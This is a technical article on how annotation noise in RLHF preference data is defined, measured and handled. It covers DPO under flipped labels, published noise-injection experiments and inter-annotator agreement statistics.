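# Estimating annotation noise in preference data before choosing a training method

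## Preference labels and what counts as noise

Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two responses to it, and a label showing which response a reader judged better. Developers use large collections of these records late in training to steer language models towards answers that people like. The general practice is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some of the labels are mistakes, and many others are choices that a second reader would dispute. Several training methods account for this with a single assumed rate of wrong labels, which developers often guess.

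*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) describes each record, or preference pair, as a prompt, two different responses and a binary label for the better one. Professional annotators supply most of the labels, but a growing number come from ordinary chatbot users, with little quality control.

A preference label usually keeps only part of the annotator's judgment. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise labels. These are far from independent, because a contractor who misreads the prompt misreads it for all 36. Other teams show annotators two responses and have them record their preference on a graded scale. In his lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert contrasts a five-point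 scale with a tie in the middle and the eight-point scale of the early Claude models, which has no tie and so forces annotators to favor one response. Almost everyone then reduces the answer to "chosen" and "rejected", which removes the difference between a slight preference and an overwhelming one.

### From a label to a trained model

To learn from the labels, a developer needs an assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

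$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, and $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the annotator prefers $y_1$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number that rates response $y$ as an answer to $x$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$ into the probability that the annotator prefers $y_1$. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

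In classic RLHF, the developer trains a separate network, the reward model, to output $r$. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the preferred response of a pair and $y_l$ the rejected one. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce responses with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

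Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. For any reward function, the language model that best trades reward against drift has a known form: it multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Solving that expression for $r$ gives the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

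$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\big(g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big), \qquad g(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns response $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and a frozen reference copy assigns it $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. So $g(y)$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of $y$. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. The margin $m$ is the difference between the model's implicit rewards for the two responses. The formula gives the loss for one pair, and training minimises its average over the dataset.

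In one example pair, the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −40. At the start of training, the trained model is identical to the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$. Some steps later, the trained model gives the two responses −40 and −43, so the preferred response has risen by 2 and the rejected one has fallen by 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in PyTorch's *DPOLoss*, the margin is $0.1 \times (2+3) = 0.5$. Then $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$ and the loss is 0.47.

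Suppose the annotator had clicked the wrong button, so that the same model was trained on the same pair with the label reversed. The margin would be −0.5 and the loss 0.97. The size of the weight update matters more than the loss. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's contribution to the update scales with $\sigma$ of the negative margin, which is 0.38 for the correct label and 0.62 for the reversed one. So once the model ranks a pair correctly, a wrong label on that pair changes the weights more than a correct label would.

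### Slips, close calls and lasting differences

Misclicks are the obvious case of noise, but the literature uses the word much more broadly. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, count both "incorrect and ambiguous" pairs as noisy. *ROPO* (2024) also includes both in its figure of 20% to 40% noise across earlier studies, and *RE-PO* adds inconsistent instructions, varying expertise and low effort. The term therefore covers at least three different things, which call for different treatment.

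A slip is a label that the annotator would take back on a second look, because they clicked the wrong option or read a response too fast. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a likely example in a public dataset of ratings from 0 to 100. One annotator rated the same response twice, giving it 1 one time and 47 the other, though it only repeated the prompt word for word. The annotator probably gave the 47 without reading the response.

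A close call is a pair in which a careful annotator could prefer either response. In the same dataset, an annotator rated a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 and later 54. The answer can be read as balanced or as evasive, so more care would not settle which rating is the mistake.

Some disagreements last because people have different, stable preferences. One reader wants a long answer and another a short one, and each would choose the same way tomorrow. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) took pairs from two datasets on which annotators had chosen opposite responses and sorted them by likely cause. Length was a factor in 38% of the sampled disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other. Underspecified prompts were a factor in 20% and 22%, and some pairs had several causes. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather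 than annotator error.

That conclusion is stronger than the method supports. The study excluded pairs on which no annotator had more than a slight preference, which removed many close calls. Its ten categories also include none for annotators' slips, since the one labelled "errors" covers mistakes in the responses. A misclick on a pair of responses of unequal length would probably have been recorded as a disagreement about length. The study is therefore weak evidence about how rare slips are, though it is good evidence that people have plenty of honest reasons to disagree.

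Some labels don't fit neatly into one of the three groups. In Ghafouri and colleagues' data, one annotator rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The annotator most likely had no preference to record. Asked to compare two greetings, this annotator would choose at random, which makes the pair mathematically an extreme close call. Ghafouri and colleagues object to grouping random choices with close calls, because a wavering judgement carries some information about values and a random choice carries none. They also point out that one annotator may read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. In the labels, this looks like a lasting difference in values, though clearer instructions might remove it.

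### A pair with no slips and 48% disagreement

The clean preference probability, $p^*$, is the chance that an annotator who makes no slips prefers the first response of a pair. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, define the same kind of quantity for a person drawn at random from the population, and treat each recorded label as one draw.

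Let $p^* = 0.6$, and let two careful annotators label the pair independently. They disagree when one picks the first response and the other the second, which happens with probability

$$0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.48.$$

If 60% of annotators prefer one response and 40% prefer the other, two independent labels will conflict nearly half the time, even if neither annotator makes a mistake. The Bradley–Terry model can represent this disagreement without modification. A reward difference of $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ predicts a 60:40 split and minimises the average loss over many labels. The 40% of labels that go against the majority keep the learned rewards close together. If a developer deleted them as errors, training would push the rewards apart without limit.

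Most datasets, however, have only one label per pair. When $p^* = 0.8$, that label favours the preferred response four times in five, but it doesn't record how close the call was. Azar and colleagues show that DPO can then fit the pair as if the preference were certain, driving the probability of the rejected response towards zero. The allowance for close calls therefore depends on averaging over many similar pairs, and it weakens as a model starts to memorise individual ones.

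The figure of 0.6 can also arise in different ways. Each annotator might choose the first response 60% of the time, or 60% of annotators might always choose the first and 40% always the second. The pooled labels would look the same in both cases. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two, because annotators would contradict themselves 48% of the time in the first case and never in the second. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but is missing from the training data, including the annotator's identity.

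### Random flips, and two different rates

Slips need an addition to Bradley–Terry. The simplest is the random-flip model, which Chowdhury and colleagues adopt. An annotator first arrives at a label according to $p^*$, and then, with probability $\varepsilon$, the reverse of that label enters the dataset. The flip rate $\varepsilon$ lies below one half and is the same for every pair. The chance that the record favours the first response becomes

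$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p^* + \varepsilon\,(1-p^*).$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses an early version, for people's comparisons of short clips of simulated robots and video games. The team assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random. Half of random answers match the intended one, so this amounts to $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Their reason was that people make errors at a constant rate however obvious the comparison is, whereas under Bradley–Terry the weaker clip's chance of winning shrinks towards zero as the reward gap grows. With a reward lead of 5, Bradley–Terry alone gives the weaker clip a 0.7% chance of winning, and 5% flips raise this to 5.6%. On a 60:40 pair, the same flips only lower the stronger clip's chance from 0.60 to 0.59.

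A constant rate is a strong assumption. Tired annotators may make more mistakes on long responses, and *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* notes that errors and biases can favour one side. Even if the rate is constant, the labels on a pair do not determine $\varepsilon$. A recorded share of 0.6 fits $p^* = 0.6$ with no flips, $p^* = 0.625$ with 10% flips, and $p^* = 1$ with 40% flips. A thousand more labels would give a more precise estimate of the share but would not distinguish between these cases.

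The error rate, $e$, is a different quantity. It is the share of labels that name the worse response, and it presupposes that each pair has one correct answer. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) takes this view, treating a dataset as a mixture of correctly and incorrectly annotated pairs, which a developer should separate. For two solutions to a sum, one right and one wrong, that is reasonable. For two poems it means declaring the majority right. On that convention, with $p^*$ as the majority's share, the error rate of a pair is $e = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(1-p^*)$:

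| Clean preference probability $p^*$ | Reward difference | Error rate with no flips | Error rate with 5% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 40% | 41% |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 20% | 23% |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 5% | 9.5% |
| 1.00 | unlimited | 0% | 5% |

The two rates are equal only in the bottom row, where all careful annotators agree. In the rows above, most of the labels counted as errors are honest minority votes.

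This matters because some methods need a rate before training starts. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a setting for label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than full confidence in each label. The user enters the probability that labels are noisy, from 0 (the default) to 0.5. PyTorch describes its version of the setting as "encoding uncertainty about the labels". A developer could take either wording to mean the flip rate or the error rate. For slip-free pairs with $p^* = 0.6$, the flip rate is 0 and the error rate is 0.4. Chowdhury and colleagues, whose corrected loss cancels out flips on average, explicitly mean the flip rate. Their theory assumes this rate is known, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation, trying several values and comparing results on held-out data.

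An estimate of $\varepsilon$ should include only annotators' slips, but the rate at which annotators disagree also includes close calls and differences of taste. The InstructGPT training contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and the remaining 27.4% mixes all three.

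## What random label errors do to DPO

A developer who knows that some labels are wrong still has to decide whether they do enough damage to justify a special training method. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured that damage in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* by corrupting a chosen share of labels they could treat as correct. Their models are small by later standards, but papers on robust training still cite the result and sometimes overstate it.

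### An experiment with a known truth

Human labels contain errors, so the team used a reward model instead of annotators. For each of two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying in a dialogue, they trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on human preference pairs and treated its scores as the truth. The model they wanted to improve was a 770-million-parameter T5 that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example responses. It wrote eight responses to each prompt. The team grouped these at random into four pairs, labelled them with a controlled amount of noise, and ran DPO with $\beta = 0.5$.

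The measure of success was the win rate, the share of held-out prompts on which the reward model scored the DPO-trained model's response above the SFT model's. A win rate of 50% means that DPO made no improvement over the SFT model. Because the same reward model supplied both the labels and the final scores, any quirk in its scoring counts as quality.

The experiment used three kinds of noise, one at a time, at rates from 5% to 50%:

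- Random noise follows the random-flip model, with the experimenter choosing one $\varepsilon$ for all pairs.
- Stochastic noise draws each label from a Bradley–Terry model in which the reward difference is first divided by a temperature $\gamma$. A higher temperature makes the labels less predictable.
- Gaussian noise adds a separate, normally distributed error to each response's reward and then prefers the response with the higher total. It imitates labelling by an imperfect reward model.

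Stochastic and Gaussian noise mostly affect pairs with similar rewards. The team set $\gamma$ to 0.9 for a 20% noise rate on summarization. At that setting, stochastic noise gives the wrong label 47% of the time when two rewards differ by 0.1, 25% when they differ by 1, and 1% when they differ by 4. Random noise at the same overall rate gives the wrong label 20% of the time in all three cases.

"Noise rate" here means the error rate $e$, where the worse response is the one with the lower reward-model score. Under random noise, $e$ equals the flip rate $\varepsilon$. Under stochastic noise, $\varepsilon$ is zero, because the labels are those that annotators who make no slips would give if their preferences followed Bradley–Terry with rewards divided by $\gamma$. Even at $\gamma = 1$, which leaves the reward model's scores unscaled, interpolating between the team's settings gives an error rate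 of about 21% on summarization and 29% on dialogue.

### Why the losses grow

Adding ten percentage points of label noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when noise was above 40%. Training still helped at 45% noise, where the win rate stayed above 50%, but at 50% noise it made the model worse.

At equal rates, the three kinds of noise did about equal harm, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the rate matters rather than the type. This makes it difficult to choose a setting, because the harm in this experiment followed the error rate, whereas a correction for random flips needs the flip rate.

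The shape of the curve follows largely from how DPO updates a model. At the start of training every margin is 0, so a correct label and a reversed one push the model equally hard in opposite directions. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is reversed, the average push shrinks to $1-2\varepsilon$ times what it would be with clean labels. It is still in the right direction as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, but the model needs more pairs to distinguish it from the variation between examples. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) analysed a simplified model early in training. They found that when the data are hard to separate, the number of examples needed to stay accurate grows at least as fast as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

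| Share of labels reversed | Average pull, relative to clean labels | Examples needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times |

Extra pairs can largely make up for the error rates in the first few rows. At a 50% error rate, the labels carry no information, so no number of pairs is enough. Training still changes the weights, which probably explains why the win rate fell below one half.

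Im and Li also trained Llama-3.1-8B on labelled statements about particular behaviours, with flip rates from 0 to 50%, and measured how often it ranked new pairs correctly. Accuracy began to fall at a higher noise rate for "willingness to make acausal trades" than for "desire to remove safety precautions". The model's internal representations of the two classes of statement were farther apart for the first behaviour. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model lost accuracy at lower noise rates on both. The noise rate at which accuracy starts to fall therefore depends on the data and the model, so 30% is not a general safety limit.

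### Regularization and filtering

Gao and colleagues tried two common ways to reduce overfitting. Raising $\beta$, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, did not reduce the harm and sometimes added to it. Raising the dropout rate, the share of units randomly switched off during training, clearly lowered the win rate.

Filtering worked better. The team computed a confidence for each pair, $\sigma$ of the reward difference, and discarded pairs below a threshold. A threshold of 0.8, which keeps only pairs whose rewards differ by at least 1.39, removed more than half the data and still raised the win rate under stochastic and Gaussian noise, on both tasks and at every noise rate. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and lowered the win rate. No threshold helped under random noise, because wrong labels are as common among clear-cut pairs as among close ones.

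Two features of this filter limit how far the result applies in practice. It used the reward model that defined the correct labels, which no developer has. It also considered only the size of the reward difference, not whether the recorded label agreed with its direction. Checking the direction would have exposed every wrong label, including the random ones, but a developer with a perfect reward model would not need the labels.

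### The thirty-point figure

The study's abstract reports only the steepest part of the curve, where a ten-point increase in noise "can lead to" a 30-point drop in win rate. Only the results section mentions that noise must already exceed 40% for this to happen. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye et al., 2025) repeats both numbers in its introduction without that condition. Im and Li cite the study more loosely, as evidence that performance can be "highly sensitive" to noise.

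Win rate cannot fall by 30 points for every ten points of label noise as a general rule. It cannot start above 100%, and it was still above 50% at 45% noise, so the first 45 points of noise lowered it by less than 50 points. At 30 points for every ten, they would have lowered it by 135.

For a developer whose labels are, say, 15% wrong, the measured curve puts the gain from removing all the harm below 15 points, not the 45 suggested by the figure without its condition. A real method would recover only part of that gain. Robust methods can also perform worse than plain DPO where they are not needed. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters learned to turn commands about prioritizing health workers into reward functions. On this single task, with no noise added, plain DPO had a win rate of 55.0%, against 40.0% and 35.3% for two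 robust variants.

### Noise injection on newer models

Later teams repeated the basic experiment with newer models. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used much the same two tasks, with GPT-5 as the judge. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* has results for dialogue and for UltraFeedback, a broader set of prompts. Both papers reversed labels at random. The win rates below are for plain DPO.

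| Experiment | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B, summarization | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen-3-1.7B, summarization | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |
| *On Symmetric Losses*, dialogue | 84.5% | 81.8% | 79.6% |
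| *On Symmetric Losses*, UltraFeedback | 60.3% | 58.3% | 55.5% |

In every row, ten points of added noise lowered the win rate by less than six points on average. *ROPO* reports a steeper fall of up to 14.4% when 20% of labels were flipped, but even that is about 7% for every ten points of noise.

Wang and colleagues point out that the original human labels already contain errors, so the first column does not represent clean data. Injected flips also correct some of those errors. If the original error rate is $e_0$, flipping a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels at random gives a total error rate of $e_0 + \varepsilon(1-2e_0)$. With $e_0$ at 25%, roughly what Im and Li cite for the dialogue data, the three columns represent total error rates of 25%, 35% and 45%. DPO still beats the SFT model in the last column, as it did at 45% in the 2024 experiment.

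Robust losses often beat DPO even with no added label flips. *ROPO* reports a 16% advantage on summarization and takes it as a sign of noise in the original labels. Results from Wang and colleagues weaken that inference by showing that a loss can beat DPO for reasons unrelated to wrong labels. On summarization with Llama-3.2-3B, their robust loss reached 86.3% against DPO's 72.2%, but IPO, a squared-error alternative to DPO with no setting for a noise rate, reached 86.5%.

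Xu and colleagues found a much sharper decline than the gentle curve in the other results. They trained Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on a version of the dialogue data in which the preferred and rejected responses are easy to tell apart. With 10% of labels reversed, DPO's win rate fell from 87.0% to 34.1%, although the model still ranked 93.5% of test pairs correctly. Their noise was pair-dependent. A formula based on features such as response length chose which labels to reverse, so a model could learn the pattern. DPO also gives extra weight to reversed labels late in training, which may have made the decline worse.

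The size of that collapse is uncertain. On UltraFeedback, the same model's win rate fell to 56.4% at 20% flips and rose again to 64.7% at 30%, so individual results from this experiment deserve little weight. With Llama-3.1-8B, the drop from 20% to 40% flips was only 6.8 points. The collapse is still a reason not to extend the 2024 finding that only the rate matters. None of the three kinds of noise in the 2024 experiment systematically favoured a particular feature of the responses.

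### Unreliable supervisors

DPO fared much worse in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025). To imitate people supervising work that is too hard for them, the researchers had small models supervise larger ones on school mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following. The small model first wrote the example answers for supervised fine-tuning. A classifier built on the same small model then chose between pairs of the larger model's answers, and those choices became the labels for DPO.

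Fine-tuning still worked reasonably well, and the larger model outperformed its supervisor. DPO then added little or nothing. When a 2-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one on mathematics, accuracy was 35.9% after one round of DPO and 34.1% after four. The team's alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the same kind of comparison to improve the example answers. A model-written answer replaces the existing one if the supervisor prefers it, and the team then fine-tunes again from scratch. Accuracy with this method was 36.5% after one round and 37.9% after four.

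Several differences from the 2024 experiment could explain DPO's failure. Ye and colleagues stress that the errors in their labels are systematic. A small model that gets one type of problem wrong will repeatedly label the same wrong solution as better, and more data of that type strengthens the mistake, whereas random flips average out. Two DPO variants that assume random flips, cDPO and rDPO, reached 35.3% and 33.9% after four rounds, close to plain DPO, which fits this explanation. The classifier may also have been wrong more often because it was judging answers from a stronger model. An error rate above 40% would fall on the steep part of the curve even if the errors were random.

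DPO did improve the same model when the team replaced the classifier's choices with correct ones, so the flawed starting model cannot be the whole explanation. The improvement was greatest with a small $\beta$, which permits large changes. With the classifier's unreliable choices, a small $\beta$ let the model learn the classifier's mistakes, while a large one kept it too close to its starting point to correct its own. Discarding uncertain labels helped here too. Accuracy after one round was 36% with the classifier's most confident 15% of choices and 32% with all of them.

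Repetition probably contributed to the later decline, because each round of DPO trains on answers from a model already trained on earlier label errors. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), repeated DPO on Llama-3.2-3B raised the win rate from 58.2% to 63.9% with no added noise, but lowered it from 49.2% to 42.8% at a noise ratio of 0.7. If that ratio is the share of labels reversed, most of the labels were wrong and a decline is unsurprising. Repetition also cannot explain why the mathematics model gained so little in its first round.

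The two experiments also measured success differently. In the 2024 experiment, a model could win by matching the reward model's style preferences, while an answer in the mathematics experiment counted only if its final number was right.

Ye and colleagues also tested labels from people, who had between 30 seconds and a minute to compare two answers to everyday instructions. With these labels, DPO with a small $\beta$ improved the model quickly before levelling off. The team suspects that the comparisons were fairly easy despite the time limit, which would make these labels more reliable than the small models' choices.

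## Measuring how often annotators disagree

Researchers know how much noise they inject into a dataset, but a developer with ordinary human labels has to estimate it, usually starting from how often two annotators pick the same response. Many published agreement rates are between 70% and 80%, but they are hard to compare because research teams count ties differently, use pairs of different difficulty, and sometimes compare annotators with researchers instead of with each other.

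### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, label the same 100 preference pairs and must choose one response each time.

| | Ben chooses the first response | Ben chooses the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana chooses the first response | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Ana chooses the second | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The agreement rate $A$ is the share of pairs on which they choose the same response, here $(45+30)/100 = 75\%$. Two people who never read the responses would also agree on some pairs. Ana chooses the first response 60% of the time and Ben 55%, so unrelated choices would match on $0.60 \times 0.55 + 0.40 \times 0.45 = 51\%$ of pairs. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to full agreement the annotators cover:

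$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_{\text{chance}}}{1 - A_{\text{chance}}} = \frac{0.75 - 0.51}{1 - 0.51} = 0.49$$

$\kappa$ is 1 for full agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for anything worse than chance. When both annotators choose each position equally often, chance agreement is 50% and the formula reduces to $\kappa = 2A - 1$, which would be 0.50 here.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label is much more common than the other. If Ana and Ben had both chosen the first response on 72 pairs, both chosen the second on 3, and disagreed on the other 25, with each choosing the first response in about half of those, they would still agree 75% of the time. But chance agreement would be 74%, and kappa only 0.05. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how chatbots use what they know about a user's preferences, has an extreme case. One annotator accepted all 200 pairs in a quality check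 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of pairs and kappa was 0. With only one rejection, the sample contains almost no information about whether they would reject the same pairs, so the low kappa doesn't mean they were guessing.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between two labels on the same pair, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. For Ana and Ben, alpha is also 0.49. Alpha has an advantage when many annotators each label a different part of the data, as in most preference datasets.

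| Statistic | Ties | Missing labels | More than two annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | The developer excludes them, counts them as a third choice, or counts them as compatible with either response | Only pairs that both annotators labelled count | Average over every combination of two annotators |
| Cohen's kappa | A third category; weighted kappa gives partial credit for a near miss | Only pairs that both annotators labelled count | Defined for two; Fleiss' kappa extends the idea |
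| Krippendorff's alpha | A third category, or the middle of a scale | Every pair with at least two labels counts | Any number |

Quadratically weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two labels. If "first", "tie" and "second" are coded as −1, 0 and 1, a disagreement between "tie" and either other label counts a quarter as much as one between "first" and "second".

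Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend Cohen's kappa for two annotators, Fleiss' kappa for more when everyone labels every item, and Krippendorff's alpha when they don't. They advise against percent agreement, though for two-way choices with both labels about equally common, it gives the same information as kappa, which can be calculated directly from it. Correcting for chance agreement matters more when comparing tasks with different numbers of options. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had people pick the best of four responses, and reports that its authors agreed with each other about 60% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that its researchers agreed on 73% of two-way choices. After correcting for chance levels of 25% and 50%, the two figures are nearly the same, at 0.47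 and 0.46.

None of the three statistics can detect a mistake that everyone makes. Two annotators who both favour confident but wrong answers will agree with each other. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could shift many annotators' choices in the same direction, though there is no data yet to support this.

### The order of the responses

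Annotators may also share a preference for one position on the screen. Suppose Ana and Ben each click the second response without reading on 40% of pairs, independently of each other, and agree on every pair they both read. If both see the responses in the same order, they agree on 76% of pairs. If the software shuffles the order separately for each of them, they agree on 68%, because they no longer always choose the same response when both click the second position without reading. Kappa corrects for only part of the extra agreement, since it is still 0.43 with a shared order and 0.36 with separate ones.

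Randomizing response order also makes position effects measurable. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), human annotators favoured the second response by 5.1 percentage points. The paper suggests that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that the response read last may have made a stronger impression. Random order would have ruled out the first explanation. *PARIKSHA* (2024) tested position directly by repeating 10% of its comparisons with the options swapped. On average, human annotators and the language model judge were both more than 90% consistent.

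Other language models have been far less consistent. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) found that the largest of Google's PaLM 2 models contradicted itself on 18% of pairs, choosing the same position before and after the responses were swapped. The smallest did so on 56%. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), a model's agreement with human labels rose from 63.0% to 69.3% when the researchers moved the human-preferred response from first place to second. A fixed order can therefore shift a measured agreement rate by six points without any change in the labels' quality. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) found that GPT-4 contradicted itself after a swap more often when the two responses had similar scores, so position bias in such a judge adds noise that depends on the pair and is concentrated on close calls.

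### The same data, labelled in two ways

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, divides its causes into the data, the task and the annotators. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tried to find out which of these matters most in RLHF data. They collected new labels under different conditions for 720 preference pairs from Anthropic's public dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness.

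Thirty-three computer science students labelled pairs of responses in two formats. In one, they rated each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses, chose one or neither, and recorded whether the difference was small or large. Two students labelled each pair, and the same students used both formats, at different times and with the examples reshuffled. They were instructed to judge "quality", which was deliberately left open to interpretation.

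To compare the formats, Dsouza and Kovatchev turned the separate ratings into choices. They treated the response with the higher rating as preferred and equal ratings as no preference.

| Comparison | Same choice | Same choice, or at least one "no preference" | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two students, separate ratings | 54% | 86% | 0.38 |
| Two students, direct choice | 59% | 81% | 0.40 |
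| One student, ratings against direct choice | 60% | 88% | 0.50 |

The gap between the two percentage columns shows how much the agreement rate depends on ties. In the direct-choice format, 20% of all labels were "no preference". Together with the table's figures, this implies that two students chose the same response on about 50% of pairs and opposite responses on 19%, and that at least one had no preference on the other 31%. A developer who discards that 31% gets an agreement rate of 50/69, or about 72%. The same labels can therefore give a rate of 59%, 72% or 81%.

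Neither comparing responses nor rating them produced clearly higher agreement, contrary to the common belief that people find comparing easier. Comparisons may still capture differences that ratings miss. In the *HelpSteer2-Preference* data, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs whose two responses had received the same rating.

Most surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that a student who changed format repeated their own choice 60% of the time, hardly more often than two different students made the same direct choice. The gap is wider when measured by kappa, which gives some credit when an answer moves only as far as a tie. Even so, much of what looks like disagreement between people also appears when one person answers the question in a different form.

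Dsouza and Kovatchev called an example ambiguous if its two labels were at least three points apart. About 10% of examples were ambiguous with separate ratings, and 13% with direct choices. The two sets of ambiguous examples had an overlap of only 0.25, on a scale where identical sets score 1. They conclude that very few examples are ambiguous for everyone, and that disagreement depends more on the task format and the choice of annotators than on the examples.

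The low overlap is weak evidence that ambiguity depends on the format, because overlap would be low even if ambiguity belonged entirely to the examples. Suppose 40% of examples were contested, and each of those had an independent 30% chance of producing a wide gap in each format. Then 12% of examples would look ambiguous in each format, but only 30% of the examples that looked ambiguous in one format would also look ambiguous in the other. Two labels are too few to tell a contested example from an uncontested one. A fairer test would have the students repeat the same format, to show how much the pattern changes when the format doesn't. The study does show that a developer can't use an agreement rate measured on ratings to identify which comparisons people will dispute.

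The study's other annotators were language models with up to 8 billion parameters. In one method, a model's preference was whichever response it assigned the higher probability in context. Different models' labels agreed closely with each other (weighted kappa above 0.8 for all but one pair) but only moderately with the students' labels. The examples on which models disagreed were almost never those on which students disagreed (overlap below 0.07). Asking the models directly for a preference produced labels that matched the students' even less. These models are small and old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but *TaP* (2025) also reports more than 90% agreement among language models, compared with nearly 80% among people. Models trained on similar text share mistakes, so high agreement among them is poor evidence that few labels are wrong.

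### Published agreement rates

The rates below come from well-known preference datasets and from *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models whose annotators were students.

| Source | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Annotator with annotator | 72% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Annotator with researcher | 77% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Researcher with researcher | 73% |
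| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Annotator with annotator, contractors who labelled the training data | 72.6% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Annotator with annotator, a separate group | 77.3% |
| *RMB* | Annotator with annotator, helpfulness | 70% |
| *RMB* | Annotator with annotator, harmlessness | 86% |
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Annotator with researcher, best of four summaries | 46% |

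In the summarization study, annotators agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, and researchers agreed with each other on 73%, a difference within the margin of error. Because researchers disagree with each other about as often as annotators disagree with them, an annotator's label can't be counted as wrong just because a researcher chose differently. The study also excluded every comparison on which either person expressed indifference, which removes close calls and raises the agreement rate.

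Agreement depends at least as much on which pairs are compared as on who compares them. The same researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from a single model, and on about 80% of the easiest, which were between a model's summary and one written by a person. When they discussed the comparisons, they agreed on about 95%. Some of that increase probably came from catching mistakes and overlooked details, and some from one person persuading another, but we can't tell from the figure how much came from each.

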